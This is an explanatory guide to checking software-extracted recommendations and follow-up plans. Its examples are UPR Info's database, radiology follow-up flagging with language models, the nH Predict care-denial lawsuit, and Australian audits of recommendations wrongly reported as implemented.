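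### How UPR Info reviews suggestions

UPR Info publishes a database of UPR recommendations, which held more than 100,000 by March 2024, according to the Geneva Academy's *In Highlight* (2024). Finch's *UPR Info is making human rights recommendations more accessible* describes how staff used to maintain it. They checked the UN human rights office's website for new documents, downloaded them, and copied each recommendation into a spreadsheet. They then logged the countries, the date and the response, decided on the topic and the type of action, and uploaded the result.

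HURIDOCS and volunteer engineers from Google.org automated much of this. A crawler, a program that visits a website and fetches new files, now collects the documents. One machine-learning feature extracts the recommendations and their details, and another suggests a topic and an action type. Staff decide whether to accept each suggestion and when to publish it, and the models then learn from those decisions.

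The database runs on Uwazi, HURIDOCS' software for human rights collections. Uwazi's *How to extract metadata from your documents* explains what a reviewer does in the current version. The screen shows the model's suggestion below the existing value, in green if they match and in orange if they differ. The reviewer can open the source document beside the entry, then accept the suggestion or enter a different value. There is no button for accepting many suggestions at once, but the person who starts the model can turn on automatic acceptance, which writes the model's suggestions straight into the records.

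If the model reads the PDF, the software highlights where on the page a value came from. Uwazi's *How machine-learning (ML) extraction works* explains that it cannot do this if the model reads a separate text field, so the reviewer has to search the document. The same guide describes a feature that splits documents into paragraphs and creates an entry for each one, with no review step. Running it again on a document deletes the old entries and any corrections staff have made to them. An organisation that uses this feature to separate recommendations should compare the number of entries with the number of recommendations in the document, and finish splitting the document before correcting the entries.

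Finch reports that the work for one round of reviews fell from "nearly two months" to "a couple of weeks or less", and that UPR Info cleared a two-year backlog. Finch was writing for HURIDOCS, which built the software. The saving is plausible because the old process involved so much copying, but the crawler alone would have saved some of that time. Finch mentions "a high degree of accuracy" but doesn't give a figure or report how often staff changed a suggestion, how many wrong suggestions they accepted, or how many recommendations the software missed.

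In *Uwazi's AI-powered Metadata Extractor*, a later HURIDOCS publication, Booyzen and Piles González report that 228 documents once took about three months of manual work, whereas the software processed 30,267 recommendations in 43 hours. That is about five seconds per recommendation, so the 43 hours can hardly include careful review. They also say that the models can exceed 90% accuracy on well-defined tasks with enough data. At 90% accuracy, about 3,000 of those recommendations would have the wrong value in a given field.

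Uwazi calculates a model's accuracy using entries that already have a value, as the share of suggestions that match that value. When a reviewer accepts a suggestion, it becomes the existing value, so it presumably counts as a match. The accuracy figure could then rise just because reviewers had become less careful. Staff can also choose to train the next model on every entry that has a value, which would include wrongly accepted suggestions as training examples.

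### How well software finds follow-up advice

Radiology offers better measurements. Since 2018, radiologists at Parkland Health in Dallas have been able to insert a standard phrase, called a macro, into their reports when a patient needs another scan. The macro puts the patient in a queue for staff to contact. Many recommendations never reached the queue, often because nobody had inserted the macro. Morton's *AI accurately flags follow-up imaging recommendations* describes a February 2026 study in which Alex Treacher and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3 70B to find the recommendations by reading the reports. They refined the model's instructions on 1,000 imaging orders, then tested it on 10,000 randomly chosen reports.

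The model correctly flagged 513 reports, about six times the 83 found through macros, and its accuracy was 98.7%. RT Medical's *AI Agent Finds 6x More Cases Than Previous System*, a summary on a vendor's blog, gives a sensitivity of 99% for the model and 16% for the macros. Radiology Business' *Large language model reads radiologists' notes to flag patients for follow-up imaging* gives the model's sensitivity as 97%. The macros found only what radiologists had marked, so the comparison does not show how the model would compare with a person who reads every report.

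None of these accounts gives the precision, but it can be estimated. If 83 cases were 16% of the total, there were about 520 cases, and the model missed fewer than ten. An accuracy of 98.7% means about 130 mistakes in 10,000 reports, so around 120 were false alarms. Precision was therefore about 80%, and a sensitivity of 97% gives much the same result.

The researchers then ran the model for three months on more than 120,000 studies. It flagged 9,600, or 8%, compared with an estimated 6.4% in the test. These reports may have contained more recommendations than those in the test. If the share was the same, more than a third of the flags were wrong. Staff did not act on the flags, so the run could not show whether more patients had their scans.

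*Identifying Imaging Follow-Up in Radiology Reports* uses 6,393 reports to test whether software can match a recommendation to the scan that fulfilled it. For each of 586 patients, medical students compared a report that recommended further imaging with the patient's later reports to find the first scan that followed up the finding. They found one for 417 patients. When two students read the same reports, their agreement had an F1 score of 0.846, and the best models came close to that score.

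| Model | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, an older kind of classifier | 76.9% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned | 90.7% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o, given the whole first report | 74.0% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o, given only the recommendation and the sentence before it | 84.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, given only the recommendation and the sentence before it | 82.4% | 83.3% |

GPT-4o did better with less text. One report mentioned both a lung infection and unclear spots in the spleen, and recommended a CT scan for the spleen. Given the whole report, GPT-4o accepted a later chest X-ray as the follow-up because both reports discussed the lungs. It rejected the X-ray when given only the recommendation. So extracting the right sentence also helps at later steps.

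These results probably overstate the software's performance somewhat. A classifier had selected the first reports, so any recommendation that it missed is absent from the corpus. The students also removed very vague advice, such as "clinical correlation is recommended". A hospital's own software would have to handle both kinds of recommendation.

### Why high accuracy can hide missed recommendations

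Suppose a hospital has 10,000 reports, 500 of which contain a recommendation. Its software correctly flags 95% of the reports that contain one (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 98% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Recommendation | No recommendation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 475 | 190 | 665 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 9,310 | 9,335 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The software classifies 475 + 9,310 = 9,785 reports correctly, an accuracy of about 98%. But software that never flagged anything would be right about 9,500 reports and score 95%, while missing all 500 recommendations. Precision is 475/665, or 71%. The software wrongly flags only 2% of the reports that contain no recommendation, but there are 19 times as many of these as reports that contain one, so more than a quarter of its flags are wrong.

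Precision falls when the software is looking for something rarer. In an experiment cited in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, GPT-4 searched 10,000 real reports for mistakes. Despite good specificity, it raised about 15 false alarms for every real error it found, a precision of 6%.

Accuracy also depends on the share of test cases that contain a recommendation, so it is a poor basis for comparing products. MedImaging's *AI Tool Ensures Follow-Ups of Radiographic Findings to Prevent Diagnostic Delays* gives an older hospital tool for lung findings a sensitivity of 77.1%, a specificity of 99.5% and an accuracy of 90.3%. Those figures imply that about 41% of the test reports contained a recommendation. In live use at the hospital, the tool flagged about 5% of reports. If 5% of the test reports had contained a recommendation, the tool's accuracy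 would have been 98%, about the same as Parkland's, but it would still have missed nearly a quarter of the recommendations.

In the example, reviewers who check all 665 flagged reports can remove all 190 false alarms. They will not find the 25 missed recommendations, because those are all in the 9,335 unflagged reports that nobody opens. Their records will show that everything left in the queue is correct. Only someone who reads unflagged reports, or has another source of information about them, can find the missed recommendations.

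A small random sample is unlikely to help much. One unflagged report in 373 contains a missed recommendation, so a sample of 300 would contain 0.8 of them on average and would have a 44% chance of containing none. Even if it contained none, the hospital could not conclude that its software misses almost nothing. When a sample of *n* reports contains no misses, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 300 reports that is 1%, or 93 missed recommendations, which would make the sensitivity 84% instead of 95%. Somebody would have to read about 1,050 unflagged reports to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 25 missed recommendations.

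### Checking what the software flags

A reviewer should read the source sentence and the text around it before looking at the fields the software has filled in. The reviewer should then check five things.

1. The recommendation is in the source, with the same wording and reference number.
2. Every action in the passage has its own entry.
3. The entry includes any condition, such as "if high risk".
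4. The topic and action type follow the written rules, and a vague recommendation has not acquired a specific task.
5. The addressee and the date are right, and the entry shows whether the software found them in the text or inferred them.

Recording the reason for each correction in a word or two helps reveal faults that the edits alone would not. If "wrong date" appears 20 times, for example, it points to a fault that an engineer can fix.

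### Looking for what it missed

If an inquiry numbers its recommendations, a reviewer can find most omissions in minutes by comparing those numbers with the tracker's entries. For documents written in free prose, such as radiology reports, the reviewer needs to read a sample and check it against the tracker.

A reader will find more missed recommendations by starting with the reports most likely to contain them. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,335 unflagged reports contain a word such as "recommend", "advised" or "f/u", and 20 of the 25 missed recommendations are among them. A random 300 of these 1,000 reports would contain six missed recommendations on average, compared with 0.8 in a random 300 of all the unflagged reports. If the reader finds six, the estimate for all 1,000 is 20. The other 8,335 reports still need a separate random sample, because a word search cannot find advice in unusual wording,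 which the software is also likely to miss. This second sample will usually contain no missed recommendations. The hospital can add up the results over several months if it has not changed the software or its instructions in that time.

A second system can also help reviewers choose which reports to check. At Parkland, a radiologist has marked every report with a macro as needing follow-up, so any such report that the model fails to flag is worth checking. These reports are an easier test than most because the radiologist has used standard wording. Running an older classifier alongside a language model may also help. In the study by Park and colleagues, a majority vote among six systems, two of them older classifiers, raised the average F1 score for unexpected findings from 0.79 to 0.90. The test was small, but the two kinds of software made partly different mistakes, so the reports on which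 they disagree are worth reading.

When a reader finds a recommendation that the software missed, the next step is to search all the unflagged reports for similar wording, because if the software missed "f/u CT advised" once, it has probably missed it elsewhere.

### When to change the categories

A wrong label may come from a fault in the software or from an unclear category. Two people can find out which by independently labeling the same 50 or so entries every few months, without seeing the software's suggestions. If they agree with each other but not with the software, the software needs better instructions or examples. If they disagree with each other and the written rules don't settle it, the category needs a clearer definition, because retraining the model would only teach it one person's interpretation.

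A growing number of entries that fit no category suggests that one is missing. The system therefore needs an "other" label, or at least a count of unclassified entries. According to *About the Database*, UPR Info added topics such as youth rights and access to justice when it relaunched its database.

When a definition changes, old and new entries no longer mean the same thing. McMahon found that the balance between general and specific recommendations had hardly changed over the life of the UPR, which would have been impossible to establish if the definition of "specific" had changed in the meantime. An organisation that changes a definition should relabel the old entries, or at least record the date of the change so that nobody mistakes its effect for a trend. It should also keep a few hundred carefully checked entries out of the training data, relabel them under the new rules, and test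 each new version of the software on them before reviewers see its suggestions.

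## Reviewing automated plans and following them up

Once a recommendation is recorded correctly, software can turn it into a plan by adding an action, a date, an owner and a reminder. This requires assumptions about the person or institution concerned, which may be wrong from the start or become wrong later.

### From a finding to a plan

Suppose a radiologist's report of 10 March recommends a chest CT in six months. The software sets a due date of 10 September, names the patient's family doctor as the owner and schedules a reminder to go out on 10 October if the hospital's records still show no scan. This plan assumes that the patient will be well enough to benefit from the scan, wants it, can get to it and still sees the same doctor. It also assumes that she will have the scan at this hospital. If she has it elsewhere, the software will treat it as missing.

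Plans for institutions have similar weaknesses. If a ministry must publish guidance by June, the plan depends on the ministry still having the staff, money and legal power to do so. After a reorganisation, the tracker may send reminders to an official who no longer works on the guidance.

*Reducing Delay in Diagnosis* (Wandtke and Gallagher, 2017) describes a tracking system at the University of Rochester, in New York State, that used fixed rules to handle radiologists' follow-up recommendations. If a radiologist gave a range of dates, the system used the latest one. This avoids reminding patients who are not yet late, but a patient who should have come at the start of the range gets no reminder until the range has ended. The system left out conditional recommendations because clerical staff could not judge whether the conditions applied. When a recommendation lacked a date or a type of scan,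 staff asked the radiologist for it and always got an answer.

The family doctor alone was responsible for each plan. Wandtke and Gallagher cite earlier research in which alerts about abnormal scans went to both the family doctor and the doctor who had ordered the test. Timely follow-up became less likely, apparently because each doctor left it to the other.

Case managers, who coordinate patients' care, also weigh the patient's wishes and social circumstances, the insurer's requirements, and the available services, as Fink-Samnick (2026) explains in *Mental Health and AI in Case Management*. A reviewer will often have to ask the patient about these before approving a plan.

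### Follow-up plans from GPT-4o

Many radiology reports describe a finding without saying what should happen next. *GPT-4o for Automated Determination of Follow-up Examinations Based on Radiology Reports* (Kaya, Müller and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which the likelihood of recommending follow-up varied nearly sevenfold between radiologists, even after adjustment for differences between patients and scans.

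Kaya and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could choose the scan and the date on its own. They used 100 CT and MRI reports from cancer imaging at two German university hospitals, 25 each on the head and neck, liver, lungs and pancreas. The model received the patient's history, the referring doctor's question and the full report, with a one-sentence instruction to specify the exact time frame and type of scan. It had no guidelines to consult. A resident with five years' experience and a specialist with eight did the same task.

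Two more senior radiologists then agreed on ratings for all 300 plans. They used published guidelines to decide what follow-up each case needed and did not know who had written which plan.

| | GPT-4o | Resident | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing exactly right | 57% | 46% | 59% |
| Timing partly right, no likely harm | 39% | 29% | 31% |
| Timing wrong, possible harm | 4% | 25% | 10% |
| Covered every finding that needed follow-up | 92% | 91% | 80% |
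| Right type of scan | 90% | 94% | 95% |

Overall, GPT-4o's plans received significantly better ratings than the resident's and about the same as the specialist's. It overlooked fewer findings than the specialist but chose the wrong type of scan twice as often, though that difference could be due to chance given the sample size. In one case it left out a widened aorta. It did worst on the head and neck, where it got the timing exactly right in 8 of 25 cases, compared with 16 for the resident and 14 for the specialist. Kaya and colleagues suggest this is because the head and neck guidelines partly conflict.

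GPT-4o's plans had a median rating of 4 out of 5, and only a plan with no errors could get a 5, so at least half contained some error or omission, usually a harmless one. Kaya and colleagues imagine connecting such a model to the hospital's appointment system, so that radiologists would only have to confirm its proposals. They did not test whether a radiologist who saw those proposals would notice the four potentially harmful dates or the ten wrong scans.

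The version they tested dates from May 2024, several generations before GPT-6.2 Astra, so current models probably make fewer of these mistakes. The other radiology results that Kaya and colleagues cite come from models of about the same age. On 1,009 chest CT reports, GPT-4o-mini's advice on lung nodules followed the guidelines in 92.8% of cases, and advice from the Chinese model ERNIE-4.0-Turbo followed them in 94.6%.

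A study of pancreatic cysts suggests that the form in which a model receives a guideline can greatly affect the accuracy of its advice. GPT-4o's advice was right in 40% to 42% of cases without the guideline, and in only 24% to 25% when it could look up the guideline as plain text. With the guideline's flowcharts and tables, it was right in 90% to 92%. A newer model may already have learned the guideline in training, but a hospital still has to decide which guideline applies and give the software the current edition.

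### The Rochester tracking system

The Rochester system, called Backstop, was an early attempt to measure what happens after a plan is made. It used an ordinary database and a clerk, without AI. One month after a scan was due, the clerk looked for it in the hospital's radiology records. If it was not there, staff began contacting people. Over 13 months from February 2015, radiologists flagged 879 recommendations, and staff followed 589 of them to the end.

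| When | What staff did | Cases | Scan confirmed | Ended for a clinical reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month overdue | Clerk sent the report to the family doctor again, with a form to return | 296 | 60 | 25 |
| 2 months overdue | Clerk phoned the doctor's office | 203 | 55 | 45 |
| 3 months overdue | Radiologist phoned the doctor | 64 | 12 | 18 |
| When staff stopped tracking | Department wrote to the patient | 97 | 15 | – |

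Sending the report again settled 29% of the cases at that stage. Each kind of phone call settled nearly half, even though the calls dealt with cases that a reminder had not settled.

Wandtke and Gallagher report that the share of scans completed rose from 43.1% before intervention to 70.5% with the full system, "a 52% increase", but that rise would be 64%. The 43.1% covers only the 254 patients who had the recommended scan on time at the hospital itself. Adding the ten who came early and the nine who had a different scan that answered the question gives 273 patients, or 46.3%, the baseline for the 52%. By the end the number was 415, or 70.5%, which is 52% more than 273.

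Part of this increase came from staff learning that 35 patients had already had a suitable scan before anyone contacted their doctor, nearly all of them at other hospitals or imaging centres. If these patients are counted as complete from the start, completion rose from 308 patients (52.3%) to 415, an increase of 35%. The other 107 scans took place after staff intervened, but the study had no comparison group, so some of those patients might have come late anyway. Wandtke and Gallagher warn that a fully automated tracker could mistake scans done elsewhere for missed appointments.

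Later studies also report improvements. *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines for the Management and Follow-Up* (Aunger, Yip and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies on lung nodules, small spots that are usually harmless but can be early cancer. Ten of the studies evaluated tracking systems. In one, the rate of proper follow-up was 57% under usual care and 75% with standard wording in the reports and electronic tracking. In another, the rate rose from 65% to 84% after a hospital let doctors choose a follow-up plan with one click and had three full-time staff monitor the plans. All 31 studies favoured the intervention, but the reviewers found a serious or critical risk of bias in 20 of the 21 non-randomised studies they assessed, so the true effects are probably smaller.

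The evidence on writing directly to patients is mixed. In Rochester, letters to patients were the last resort, and 15 of the 97 patients who got one then had the scan. A Colorado system in the same review automatically notified patients and their doctors when a scan was more than 30 days late. The odds of finding lung cancer at an early stage were about 1.9 times as high with the system as without it, but the notices to patients were only one part of the system.

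Pennsylvania law has required direct notices to patients since December 2018. Carey, in *Closing the loop on incidental imaging findings*, reports on a later study by the Rochester group, which found that early notices under this law may not improve follow-up. A notice that arrives soon after the first scan may reach the patient months before she can act on it, whereas the Colorado notices went out when the next scan was already late.

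### Good reasons to end a plan

In Rochester, 92 plans rightly ended without the recommended scan. In 52 of these cases, a specialist had taken over or the problem had resolved. Another 23 patients had died or had a limited life expectancy, and seven had undergone a biopsy or surgery. Radiologists cancelled the remaining ten plans.

A biopsy can replace a scan because tissue shows directly what another image would only suggest. After a referral, the specialist decides which tests the patient needs, and the original recommendation may no longer apply. But the risk remains, so the record should show that the specialist has accepted the patient. Wandtke and Gallagher did not track what happened after referrals.

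Someone with a few months to live is unlikely to benefit from learning whether a small nodule is growing, and the trip to the hospital may be hard on her. When radiologists cancelled a plan, they usually did so because an older scan from another hospital showed that the finding had not changed. They cancelled eight of the ten plans only after the phone call between radiologist and family doctor, so software that searched just the hospital's own records would probably have kept sending reminders.

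Staff stopped tracking another 97 patients but did not count their plans as resolved. In 46 cases, the patient had not come in despite the doctor's efforts. In 24 more, the doctor knew about the overdue scan but there was still no sign that it had happened. Even after the letters, 82 patients (13.9%) remained lost to follow-up. A patient who declines a scan after someone has explained the risk has given a good reason to end the plan, but one who does not reply may have no insurance, no transport or no one to translate the letter.

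A hospital that judges its staff only by completed scans gives them a reason to ignore all this. The hospital may also have a financial interest in more scans, since the extra scans at Rochester's hospital brought in about four times what the clerk cost. Matthew Davenport, a radiologist quoted by Carey, argues that detecting most incidental findings does not improve health. US thyroid cancer diagnoses roughly tripled between 1975 and 2009, almost entirely because doctors found slow-growing tumours that caused no symptoms. A fairer measure for Rochester is the 507 patients (86.1%) who either had a scan or had a good reason not to.

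### nH Predict

A plan can also set the date when care is expected to stop. In the United States, many older people get Medicare, the public health insurance, through private insurers in a scheme called Medicare Advantage. After leaving hospital, some need weeks of nursing or rehabilitation in a nursing facility, and the insurer decides how long to pay for it. Since July 2019, naviHealth, a company now part of UnitedHealth Group, has reviewed these stays for UnitedHealth's insurance plans. Its tool, nH Predict, uses data on similar past patients to estimate how long a patient will stay, how much they will recover and where they will go afterwards.

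Such an estimate can be right on average but wrong for every patient. Suppose half of a group of similar patients need 14 days and half need 26. A prediction of 20 days matches the group's average but is off by six days for every patient.

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also describes internal naviHealth documents that the news site STAT reported on in 2023. The documents set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, and staff who missed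 it risked discipline.

The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials and that about 90% of the appealed denials were overturned. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than most, so 90% is not the error rate for all denials. The other 9,980 might include very few mistakes or thousands, and the appeals don't show which. Potter reports that across all Medicare Advantage insurers and all kinds of care in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals.

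UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anything. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care, but only about 122 doctors, called medical directors, can refuse it. The company says the medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient individually and do not rely on nH Predict. It says coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to help choose when to review a stay, but set the final dates themselves.

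Even on this account, the prediction can affect when care ends. At each review, the coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, so an earlier review date means an earlier chance of refusal.

US rules limit how an insurer may use such a prediction. A federal regulation, 42 CFR 422.101(c), requires Medicare Advantage insurers to consider the patient's medical history, the doctors' recommendations and the clinical notes when deciding whether care is medically necessary. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare explained that insurers may use software to help predict the length of a stay, but they may not end care based on the prediction alone, and the patient must be reassessed first.

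The lawsuit will probably not settle whether UnitedHealth followed this rule. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern UnitedHealth's promise in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients argue that they paid too much for their insurance because they did not get the promised review.

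The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and how the staff who worked with it were evaluated, paid and disciplined. The court also cited a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the company naviHealth and its tool, nH Predict. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, this finding does not show which of them caused the rise.

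The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict was used to refuse care. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action, and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may be pushed back, because on 1 September she let UnitedHealth amend its defence, gave the patients more time for expert evidence and told both sides to propose extensions to the other deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

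### How a target can empty the right to override

The reported 1% target would matter even if UnitedHealth's description of who decides is accurate. Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days, or 1,000 days in all. The target allows a difference of ten days across the caseload. If one patient gets an infection and needs another 12 days, the coordinator can approve them. But to meet the target, she must then keep the other 49 stays at least two days below their predicted total. If the target applies to each stay separately, the margin is less than five hours.

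She cannot refuse care, but she can schedule the next review sooner and refer a borderline case to a medical director. The medical director may judge that case fairly without ever looking at the prediction, but the target has still influenced which cases arrive and when. No one has proven that this happened at naviHealth, but the documents on pay and discipline may help show whether it did.

Such a target also makes the predictions look more accurate than they are, because staff usually follow them. A later version trained on those stays would learn that patients like these leave after about 20 days.

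Managers can still use the difference between predicted and actual stays to choose which cases to read, but they should not use it to judge the people whose job is to notice when a prediction is wrong. To judge their work, it is better to look at patient outcomes, such as how many patients returned to hospital soon after discharge, and at whether the recorded reasons for departing from the prediction are sound.

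### Approving, changing, pausing and ending a plan

A reviewer can use this checklist for a patient's follow-up or for an institution's task.

| Decision | Check first | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The action fits the finding. The date follows a guideline or has another stated basis. One owner is able to act. The person concerned can and will take part. | Who approved the plan, and the reason for the action and the date |
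| Change | A new fact justifies the change, such as a new test result or a different doctor. Any later steps still make sense. | The old and new versions, the new fact and where it came from |
| Pause | The delay is safe. Someone knows what the plan is waiting for. | The reason, the date on which the plan restarts and who will check it |
| End | The action is complete, something else has answered the question, a new owner has accepted it, the action would no longer help, or the person has made an informed refusal. | Which of these applies, the evidence, who decided and whom they told |

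The software should offer a short list of reasons and a space for details. "Clinical reasons" is too vague to check later. "Biopsy on 3 June, result benign" takes a few seconds longer to write, but from it the next doctor can see why there was no second scan.

A pause should end automatically on its restart date unless someone renews it and gives a reason. Otherwise a plan paused while a patient recovers from surgery can stay paused long after she has gone home. An unanswered reminder should never end a plan by itself. The software can pass the case to a person who has another way of reaching the patient, such as phoning the doctor's office, as the Rochester clerk did.

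Approving a plan does not oblige anyone to follow it when circumstances change. If a nurse learns that a patient cannot climb the stairs at home, she should be able to postpone the discharge at once and record the reason, without first showing that the prediction was wrong.

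## Deciding whether a recommendation has been carried out

Staff can usually check whether a patient's follow-up plan was completed by looking up a result, such as a scan or biopsy. Checking whether a public body has carried out a recommendation is harder, because the body usually reports on its own progress and may complete the recommended action without achieving its purpose.

In September 2020, Australia's Auditor-General recommended that the National Indigenous Australians Agency (NIAA), which leads federal policy for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, find ways to validate the data that funded organisations report about their own work. The agency revised the form its staff use on site visits and recorded the recommendation as implemented. The Australian National Audit Office later examined the new form and found four new questions and one amended question, none of them about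 whether the data were reliable. Staff could ask to see a sample of the data, but the funded organisation could choose to talk about its results instead.

The recommendation was meant to help NIAA find out whether the data were true. NIAA had introduced a new form, but the form did not help with this, so checking only that it existed would not have shown whether the recommendation had been carried out.

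### What the labels mean

A tracker records what a body promised and what it then did. The definitions below mostly follow those of the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), and most of the examples come from its audits or its guidance for government bodies, *Implementation of Recommendations*.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The body commits itself to doing what the recommendation asks. | Australian government bodies agreed to 152 of the 165 recommendations that ANAO made in 2020–21. |
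| Accepted in principle | The body supports the aim but promises something less, something different or nothing specific. | Australia's education department said the action was up to the states and promised to raise it with them. |
| Noted | The body promises nothing. | Australia's environment department noted three of six recommendations about a grant to protect the Great Barrier Reef. |
| Partly implemented | The action falls well short of the purpose, or has only begun. | NIAA published information once that it was meant to publish every year. |
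| Implemented | Evidence shows that the action took place and met the purpose. | The UK government's test for Grenfell recommendation 60 requires both a law and a toolkit with guidance. |
| Closed | Someone has decided that the recommendation needs no further action, for whatever reason. | NIAA closed a recommendation to revise a housing plan after deciding that a revision was impractical. |

ANAO also uses "largely implemented" for an action that falls short of the recommendation's purpose, but not "well short" of it. Two careful auditors could easily disagree about whether an action falls short or well short, so the tracker also needs to record the reasons for each label.

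A tracker's count of accepted recommendations can change considerably depending on whether it includes those agreed to in principle. In its responses to two parliamentary reports, the Australian government agreed to four of 33 recommendations, agreed to 14 in principle, noted 14 and rejected one. It accepted 18 if agreement in principle counts, and four otherwise. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) counts agreement in principle only if it comes with a commitment to a specific action.

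Agreement "with qualification" can amount to a refusal. ANAO recommended that Australia's Department of Defence write guidance on when plans for maintaining its ships need approval from its investment committee and the finance minister. Defence agreed with qualification, but said its manual already covered the subject and any further detail belonged in other documents. Another department issues some of those documents, so ANAO concluded that Defence had in effect disagreed. A different audit found that Defence had counted the government's written response to three parliamentary recommendations as their implementation, although each recommendation clearly called for further action.

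A body can also change its mind about a recommendation it has accepted. Defence had agreed to set out consistent criteria for choosing which troubled projects go on its public list of "Projects of Concern". When auditors later found no such criteria, Defence replied that fixed criteria would be "absurd" because hundreds of variables might matter, and that its existing reviews worked better. Defence may have been right, but Parliament still had its earlier agreement on record. A tracker needs a label such as "no longer accepted" so that a body can withdraw its agreement openly.

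Many recommendations may be closed without any work being done. In March 2024, the Australian government proposed a standard reply to old, unanswered parliamentary reports. In it, the government noted every recommendation and said that too much time had passed for a substantive answer. Between April and August, the government used this reply for 188 reports containing 2,464 recommendations. The number of unanswered reports on the Senate's list fell from 357 to 270 in six months. Excluding the standard replies, 28 more reports joined the list than received a response.

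### Eleven recommendations that NIAA considered implemented

ANAO's audit of NIAA examined whether the agency had done what it agreed to do, as of August 2024. The auditors read the agency's documents, met its staff and compared each action with the intent of the recommendation. NIAA had closed 11 of the Auditor-General's recommendations between November 2020 and November 2022, and in March 2024 it told the auditors that all 11 were implemented. The auditors found that it had fully implemented four, largely implemented one and partly implemented six.

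One of the six was the recommendation about validating data. These are the other five:

| What the recommendation asked for | What NIAA did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish procurement policies and Indigenous employment and business outcomes every year | Published them in August 2020 | Any later update |
| Adopt performance measures that show outcomes | Revised its measures | An adequate outcome measure in 14 of the 16 |
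| Revise a plan for remote housing so that the public has accurate information | Discussed changes with the Northern Territory government | The revision |
| Set up checks on whether Aboriginal communities have a real say in housing decisions | Arranged to place an officer in a Northern Territory department | A work plan showing how the officer would do this |
| Write and carry out risk plans for the housing programme | Wrote its own plan and helped with a joint one | Most of the monthly reviews its own plan required |

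In several of these cases, NIAA closed the recommendation once it had produced a document or made an arrangement, before anyone could know whether it would work. It closed the recommendation on risk a month after writing its own plan, when hardly any monthly reviews were due. The officer started work seven months after NIAA closed the recommendation that the post was meant to fulfil. In June 2023, NIAA told its audit committee that closure would now require evidence of how a new policy worked in practice, as well as the policy itself.

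The housing plan differs because the closure report itself said it "would not be practical" to amend the plan so late in the programme. Although the two governments later extended the programme by a year, that may have been a fair reason to stop, but it did not justify telling the auditors that the recommendation had been implemented.

NIAA had a closure report for each of the 11 recommendations, but the files had several defects:

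- The report on the housing plan came with no supporting evidence.
- All 11 reports named the responsible senior official, but none gave the date of that official's approval, and only one had evidence of the approval attached.
- Six contained the approval of the head of internal audit, also undated.
- The audit committee, which advises the agency's head on whether its controls work, received only one of the 11 reports. It still endorsed, approved or agreed to every closure, and its minutes recorded how many recommendations it had closed but not which ones.

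A recommendation may have been carried out even if the paperwork is poor. The auditors found that NIAA had fully implemented one recommendation that it closed without giving the committee any update beyond the original recommendation and response. But the committee could not have told that recommendation apart from the housing plan.

The same audit covered Indigenous Business Australia, a smaller public body whose audit committee did ask for evidence. By September 2022, its register listed six parts of the Auditor-General's recommendations as "completed". The committee asked what staff had done and how they knew it was enough. Staff produced evidence for five parts but found too little for the sixth, so they reopened it. They closed it again in July 2024, and the auditors agreed that the recommendation containing it had been implemented.

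### How often reported statuses are wrong

NIAA's results were worse than usual, though 11 recommendations is a small number. In earlier audits of this kind, ANAO checked 72 of its own recommendations that government bodies had reported as implemented.

| What the auditors found | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 42 | 58% |
| Largely implemented | 11 | 15% |
| Partly implemented | 14 | 19% |
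| Not implemented | 5 | 7% |

Of the 72 recommendations ANAO examined, 30 (42%) were not fully implemented. ANAO's summary says about a quarter were only partly implemented or not implemented at all, which leaves out those that were largely implemented. In ANAO's annual survey, government bodies report implementing roughly 80% of its recommendations within two years. If only 58% of those were fully implemented, as with the 72, the rate of full implementation would be about 46%. ANAO chose which bodies to examine, so the rate elsewhere may be different.

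People made the mistakes at NIAA. Software that took its statuses from the same register would have repeated all seven, and a language model writing a progress report from those statuses would have listed seven unfinished recommendations as finished. A model that could also read the recommendations and the closure reports would probably have flagged the problem with the housing plan, and it could have checked NIAA's website each August for the missing annual update. But it could not have predicted from the closure file on risk that staff would later skip most of the monthly reviews.

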